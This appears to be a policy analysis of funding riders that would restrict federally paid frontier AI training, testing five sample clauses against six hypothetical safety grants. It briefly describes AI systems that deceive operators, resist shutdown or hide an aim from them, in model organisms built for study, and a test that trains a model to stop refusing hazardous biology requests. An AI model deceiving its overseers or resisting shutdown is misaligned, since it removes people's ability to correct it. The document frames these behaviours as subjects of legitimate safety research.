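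Scores on about half the tests mostly tracked general capability. The MT-Bench result fits the history of RLHF, because people tend to prefer answers from a more competent model. On tests with negative correlations, more capable models tended to be less safe. The case for calling a project safety research is therefore stronger if it reduces sycophancy or removes knowledge about weapons, since making the 2024 models more capable would not have produced the same result.

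How a project measures safety could matter as much as what it studies. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy itself, and the other only 20.1%. A grant applicant could use the first measure to present a more accurate model as a safer one.

They also found high correlations for tests such as QuALITY, which are used in research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Anthropic's April 2026 project belongs to this field, so its results would need careful checking to show a benefit to safety beyond better performance.

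These figures describe 2024 models and may have changed. The method also compares different models, whereas a safety researcher usually compares one model before and after a change. If new training raises a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its general ability, the gain is real even though scores on the test correlate with capability across models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can hold the model constant, but argue that they tend to stop doing so once a test becomes popular. The paper does not cover interpretability, which lacked well-established tests.

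Later research has separated safety from capability more directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by a team with the same lead author, tests whether a model will say something it does not believe when pressured to lie. Larger models gave more accurate answers in general but were not more honest. The August 2026 study checked whether each model had lost ability compared with its original version. For three of the seven failures that human researchers worked on, none of their ideas both passed that check and scored above zero. Some ideas improved safety but reduced general ability too much, which would be hard to explain if the safety and ability tests measured the same thing.

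An agency could use such comparisons to decide whether to renew a project, by asking for safety and capability scores from before and after the work. They would be less help with a new application, because the researchers would not yet have results. A team could promise to work on a failure that gets worse as models become more capable, but an official would still have to judge whether the team's method was likely to succeed.

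### Access to frontier models or more time

Some people object to any limit on frontier training because they think alignment research depends on it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to build human-level AI but describes this argument for one. According to the argument, researchers need powerful models to study, since findings from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. They can also use powerful models as assistants, so alignment research speeds up as AI improves.

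The August 2026 study gives more support to the second reason. Its agents ran on an advanced model, but most of the models they trained had 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the resulting methods worked on larger models. Researchers can therefore do some valuable alignment work on small models. But the study covered failures that were well known. Chen and colleagues warn that new failures may appear in frontier models before anyone has written a test for them, and small models may not show those failures.

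Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research is useful only if developers can slow down. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research raises the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely and capability research raises the level it has built. Evaluations can show that a developer is about to build AI more capable than it can handle safely, but this warning has little value if nobody can stop.

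They also argue that slower development gives researchers more time with each generation of models. If researchers can finish ten safety projects a month with the newest model, and it remains the newest for a year, they finish 120 before a more capable one arrives. If a race cuts that year to six months, they finish 60. The next model may help them work faster, but it would also do so under slower development, and they would have longer to use it before it was replaced.

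This is a good answer to the claim that faster AI progress automatically helps alignment, but it depends on researchers keeping their money and access to models during the slowdown and not running out of useful experiments. They might learn less from the twelfth month with the same model than from the first. They could also spend much of the extra time on problems that a more capable model would solve quickly, or miss problems that only a more capable model would reveal. These are reasons to expect less than double the progress from double the time, but they do not show that a race would produce more.

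The argument from time supports a pause that covers private developers, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, much more strongly than it supports a cut in federal money. Companies would keep training at the same speed after such a cut.

The argument from access does not justify much federally funded frontier training either. Researchers can study or use models that companies have already trained. Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, and a university could afford that. But it could not buy the early version of Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 helped to align, because Anthropic does not sell it. A university team would need Anthropic's cooperation as well as a grant to repeat that experiment.

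## Five ways to write the restriction, tested on six research projects

Congress could base a restriction on what researchers advocate, how much computing they use, what a model can do, why they are training it, or whether a review board has approved the work. The choice determines which safety projects keep their funding. Of five sample clauses, the one that best separates a new frontier model from smaller safety projects limits the training compute a grant can pay for. But it allows funding for a project that deliberately makes a model better at hazardous biology.

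### Five sample clauses

The clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any bill. Each would begin, "None of the funds made available by this or any other Act for fiscal year 2028 may be used", and continue in one of these ways:

- Advocacy clause: "to advocate or promote the training of hazardous artificial intelligence."
- Compute clause: "to train an artificial intelligence model with more than 10²³ floating-point operations."
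- Capability clause: "to train or operate an artificial intelligence model that can deceive its operators, resist shutdown, substantially help a person make a biological weapon, or carry out AI research without human direction."
- Purpose clause: "to train an artificial intelligence model for the purpose of increasing its capabilities. This section does not apply to alignment research, evaluation or interpretability research."
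- Review clause: "for training that officials reasonably expect to give an artificial intelligence model a hazardous capability, unless a review board has approved the project in writing."

The advocacy clause copies the gun research rider, the capability clause simplifies Foushee's amendment, and the review clause resembles the 2014 pause on virus research. A real law would also need definitions. In these tests, a hazardous capability is one that could cause mass harm or help a model escape human control.

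### Six grant proposals

Now suppose that six teams apply for federal money:

1. A university team wants to find out how an open model with 8 billion parameters decides whether to refuse a request. It will run the model and record its internal numbers, but not train it.
2. An alignment team will use preference training to make an open model with 70 billion parameters follow instructions more reliably and admit when it does not know an answer.
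3. Testers will train the same 70-billion-parameter model to stop refusing and to do as well as it can at hazardous biology, to measure the worst that a malicious user could achieve.
4. Researchers will make a model organism by training the 8-billion-parameter model to hide a harmless aim from its operators. Other teams will then try to find the aim.
5. A national laboratory will train a new frontier-scale model with 1 trillion parameters and publish a full record of the training, as a baseline for safety research.
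6. A team will run AI agents, built on a company's frontier model, that carry out 1,600 half-hour alignment experiments on models with 7 billion parameters.

The usual formula shows how large these projects are:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training fragments

If developers originally trained the open models on 15 trillion fragments of text, the two main ones needed:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

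6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Both totals are above a limit of 10²³ and below one of 10²⁵. The additional training in each grant is far smaller. Suppose the preference training uses 1 billion fragments, the misuse test 200 million and the model organism 50 million, while the national laboratory trains its new model on 15 trillion.

| Project | Original training, FLOP | Training the grant pays for, FLOP |
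|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | None |
| Preference training, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Worst-case misuse test, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Deceptive model organism, 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| New frontier-scale model, 1 trillion | None | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Alignment agents, experiments on 7 billion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

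These figures are rough. Preference training also requires generating and scoring answers, which could multiply its total several times, but even ten times the total given here would be less than a twentieth of 10²³.

### Which training counts

The compute clause forbids training a model "with more than 10²³" operations, but it is ambiguous about which training counts. If it covers only the training the grant pays for, it stops only the national laboratory. If it covers all the training the model has ever had, it stops every project that trains anything, including a model organism whose funded training uses about 1/40,000 of the limit.

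The interpretability project survives both readings because the team trains nothing.

Raising the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would make the two readings give the same result for all six projects, but the ambiguity would matter again for projects that used larger open models. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, before any grantee started working with it.

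Congress could settle the question by adding the words "in training paid for with those funds". It would then have to stop applicants from splitting a large run into smaller ones. For example, two grants could each pay for 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model, or a company could pay for most of a run and use a grant for the rest. To prevent this, Congress could count all federally funded training of a model and its copies together, along with any privately funded part of the same run.

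*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that already existed, it would count only further training and ban more than 10²³ FLOP of it. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from inspectors. Of the six projects, only the national laboratory's would exceed even the lowest of these limits. The draft also counts low-precision arithmetic in full, so a developer could not reduce the official total by switching to a lower-precision number format.

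Any fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²³ in four years. They also see early signs that developers can make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers questions, which a limit on training would not cover.

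### What each clause would do

The table applies the five clauses to the six proposals, with separate columns for the two readings of the compute clause. "Unclear" means two careful officials could disagree.

| Project | Advocacy | Compute, funded training only | Compute, all training | Capability | Purpose | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
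| Preference training | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Misuse test | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Barred if it succeeds | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Model organism | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Unclear |
| New frontier-scale model | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Probably barred | Unclear | Needs approval |
| Alignment agents | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |

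The advocacy clause stops none of the six projects, because it restricts only what agencies pay people to argue.

The capability clause harms safety research the most. Even an 8-billion-parameter model can give misleading answers when its instructions encourage them, and the clause sets no threshold for how often or how well a model must deceive. An official could therefore refuse to fund a study of the model's inner workings. Deleting "operate" would protect that study but not the preference training. That team's grant could still be illegal because the team starts with a model that sometimes bluffs, even though it is trying to correct the bluffing.

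Compute limits also have a practical advantage. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict models by what they can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave preliminary estimates of how ready various controls were for use. They saw no technical obstacle to defining compute thresholds, but thought that capability thresholds and bans on particular lines of AI research would take significant effort to put into practice.

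### The misuse test

Under the capability clause, the misuse test is lawful only if the altered model turns out to be useless for making biological weapons. If the model would help, the agency has paid to train a forbidden system, even though that is the result the government most needs to know about. An official who wanted to stay out of trouble would have a reason to fund a weak test.

The compute clause has the opposite fault on its narrow reading. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, the additional training costs very little:

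8.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 58 chip-hours, or about $120

A serious test would repeat the training many times and use much more compute, but still far less than any limit that left room for ordinary research. The clause would therefore let a team produce a model with dangerous biology skills without imposing any conditions on what happened to the model afterwards.

The purpose clause has the same gap, because its exception for evaluation covers the test but doesn't require the team to keep the altered model secure. Congress could make the exception conditional on the team storing the model's parameters on a secured computer, not releasing them, and deleting them once the agency has accepted the results. An auditor can check those conditions without deciding what the researchers intended.

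Review suits this project better than the other small ones because its danger is real and a board could examine the security plan before training began. The model organism is a harder case because a small model with a harmless secret could not cause mass harm, but a board member might argue that hiding an aim from operators would help a model escape human control. The board could avoid arguing about every such project by publishing a general exemption for narrow flaws in small models.

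### A frontier model for safety research

The national laboratory has a reasonable case for its project. Safety researchers who study a company's model often cannot see its training data or earlier copies, so they cannot tell when a bad trait first appeared. A complete public record would let them look back through the training for that point.

But the laboratory would also produce a powerful general model, whatever its reasons. The training would take about 62 million chip-hours and cost roughly $125 million in chip rental alone. For the same price, the government could train 125 fully documented models with 8 billion parameters each. Researchers could compare these models with one another, but small models might never develop the traits that matter most in frontier systems.

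The purpose clause gives an official no standard for weighing these arguments. If she accepts that safety baselines are alignment research, the exception covers one of the largest training runs the government has ever paid for; otherwise, the project is illegal. As a compromise, the draft treaty would let its technical body authorise and supervise a run above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations. Congress could similarly ban such runs unless a later law specifically funded one. The laboratory would then have to make its case in public rather than rely on its own description of its purpose.

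Preference training raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since it can improve both safety and usefulness. Congress could base the restriction on the training's main purpose, but applicants would soon learn to state an acceptable purpose in their proposals.

### Agents that do alignment research

Whether the agent project passes under the capability clause depends on what counts as human direction. People choose the alignment failures and the tests, while the agents choose the methods and run the experiments. A strict official might say that no person directs the research itself. The project would pass if the law required only that a person set the goal and be able to stop the work.

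The purpose clause clearly covers using agents to correct alignment failures. It less clearly covers a grant to make the agents better researchers, which could also speed up capability research. An agency could pay for the experiments under the exception and have a review board assess proposals to improve the agents.

Some supporters of a ban might not accept that this is safety research. Scher and colleagues call it an "irresponsible gamble" to rely on AI to solve alignment during a short pause. They think early systems may be unable to solve the hardest problems, or may themselves be misaligned. Their objection is to staking everything on the plan, and a small grant could help find out whether it works. But an official who shared their doubts could read "alignment research" narrowly, so an exception meant to cover such agents should name them.

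### A standing body that can move the line

No clause can settle all these cases in advance, so somebody has to interpret it. Article VIII of the draft treaty gives that task to a standing body. The article restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- Methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
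- Ways to spread training across unmonitored computers, or to evade the compute limits.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort this research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and prevent "prohibited" research. They would also have to avoid helping with prohibited research, and the article's list of such help starts with funding and includes teaching, hosting and publishing. Because governments would have to stop private projects too, a researcher could not escape the rule by finding another funder. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country could start with limits on funding and publication, so a rider could be an early step towards such a treaty.

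The division could also change the boundary between the two classes when conditions changed or when a researcher asked. The head of the treaty's technical body could make an urgent change immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each could veto the change.

This would help a researcher who wanted an answer before she hired anyone. But the article would leave the legal status of much alignment research unclear. It encourages work on applications such as medicine and climate modelling but does not mention alignment. A better method of preference training could count as a way to make general-purpose AI more capable, even if the experiments used very little compute. A separate rule would limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. A new alignment method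 would not be on that list, so researchers could try it only in smaller runs until the technical body approved it.

Congress could borrow the flexible boundary and protect researchers from its main risk, that officials widen a ban halfway through a project. It could let a board narrow the restriction immediately but widen it only for new grants. The board could also publish its rulings, so that a decision about one model organism would help the next team.

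The law would have to give the board real discretion. Under Foushee's amendment, the defence secretary would decide which systems pose an unacceptable risk to human control, but these would have to include "any system that has demonstrated the capability to resist shutdown". A secretary who thought developers had since corrected such a system might have little discretion to clear it.

### Checking what researchers do

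An agency also needs a way to check whether a team is doing the work it described. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for verifying compliance with an international ban. Eight are meant to uncover or deter secret projects, twelve apply to organisations inspectors already know about, five concern the use of AI chips, and three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

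Enforcing a ban on discovering better training methods would depend mainly on documents and people, because inspectors could not rely on looking for large computers. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released language models. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the limit in the sample compute clause.

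Federal agencies have an advantage here, because their grantees have names, addresses and contracts. Several of the mechanisms would fit into the existing grant system:

| Mechanism | How an agency could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registering research plans | Compare the proposal with the finished work | Nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to |
| AI review of code and records | Report possible violations without exposing the rest of the work | Someone could deceive the reviewing AI, or it could do the job badly |
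| Signed statements from several employees | Require them with each annual report | Ineffective against a determined and skilled cheat |
| Records available on request | Audit a sample of projects | Weaker evidence than an inspector on site |
| Full-time auditors | Station one at a national laboratory that trains large models | Too costly for a small university team |

The auditors have a precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Some of the other mechanisms, such as lie detectors and sting operations, make sense only for a ban among countries that do not trust one another, which is the case Scher set out to address.

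Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could harm research that the ban does not cover. A university might turn down a $200,000 interpretability grant rather than install employee monitoring software. The checks should therefore depend on the project. A team that trains nothing might only have to keep records, while the misuse testers would have to account for every copy of their model.

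### Relabelling and minimum shares for safety

A purpose test encourages research teams to relabel their work. Capability teams may call their work alignment to qualify for an exception for alignment research, and safety teams may propose studies of "reliability" rather than "deception" to avoid a capability ban. The safety teams' relabelling would make their research harder for other scientists to find and for officials to supervise.

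The same problem affects proposals to reserve a share of computing power for safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that the government could require companies to use a set percentage of their computing power for safety research. In its example, at least 70% of computing power would serve customers and at least 25% would go to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

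Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built an economic model of how such minimum shares might work. In its main scenario, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. If minimum shares cut capability research to 7.7%, it slows by this factor:

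√(50 ÷ 7.7) ≈ 2.5

The company's total compute keeps doubling every six months, which makes up for part of the loss. Getting from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 30 months instead of 18.

The scenario assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if development continues at full speed. Minimum shares lower that chance by 15 to 71 percentage points across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the chance by 5.4 points, because the company spends more time operating dangerous models. These numbers come from judgements fed into a model, so they are not forecasts, but they show that the value of a minimum share depends on whether it is used for real safety research.

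Gan notes that a regulator enforcing minimum shares would have to observe how a company classifies its compute. Suppose a company uses 5% of its compute for safety research and another 20% for preference training that improves its products. It could reach the 25% minimum by calling all of it safety research, without changing how it uses its compute. A requirement to publish the research would make this easier to notice, but published preference training can still be mostly about product quality.

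According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, as long as safety work doesn't also advance capability. If it does, extra safety research can change how fast capability advances and how much the rule costs customers, so fixing the shares early is riskier.

Congress could start with computers the government owns, where it does not have to rely on a company's accounts. Five percent of a machine with 40,000 processors is 2,000 processors, or about 17.5 million processor-hours a year, worth $35 million at $2 an hour. The law could count only projects that outside researchers had proposed, which would make it harder for a laboratory to fill the quota by relabelling work it was already doing.

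### Approval that comes too late

A review board can stop safety research by deciding slowly, even if it decides well. Suppose it can decide eight cases a month and agencies send it twelve. After a year, 48 projects are waiting, and a new applicant would wait six months. A doctoral student may have to change topics in that time, and the model she planned to test may no longer be in use.

Cautious officials lengthen the queue by sending harmless projects to the board to protect themselves from blame. Exempting whole categories of research would help more than a larger staff. If Congress or the board exempted interpretability, ordinary preference training and small model organisms, agencies might send only five cases a month, and the same board would have time to spare. Scher thinks automation could make screening research plans much faster than existing reviews of medical experiments, though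 an automated screen would also have trouble predicting what research leads to.

The clause should also say what happens if the board misses a deadline. Small projects could be approved automatically after 60 days, since the harm from a mistaken approval would usually be limited. Automatic approval would be reckless for a new frontier-scale model or a test that creates dangerous biology skills, so those projects should have to wait for the board's decision. Congress could let these teams keep paying their staff while they wait. The sample review clause probably allows this because it restricts money only for the training itself.

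### Reserving money for safety

Congress could pair a safety exception with earmarked money by adding a sentence like this, which is also an illustration: "Of the funds made available for the National Science Foundation, not less than $50,000,000 shall be for alignment, evaluation and interpretability research, to remain available until September 30, 2029." "Not less than" sets a minimum, and the end date gives officials two years to choose projects and sign grants.

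An earmark would not normally override a ban in the same law. If Congress passed this sentence with the capability clause, the agency would have $50 million for alignment research but could not spend any of it on the deceptive model organism. The drafters would have to test both provisions against the same list of projects and write the exception into the ban.

Officials could keep capability researchers from taking much of the money by giving priority to projects that companies have little commercial reason to fund, such as model organisms and independent tests that might embarrass a developer. Preference training would still be eligible, but a team would have to explain why a company that sells the resulting model should not pay for the training.
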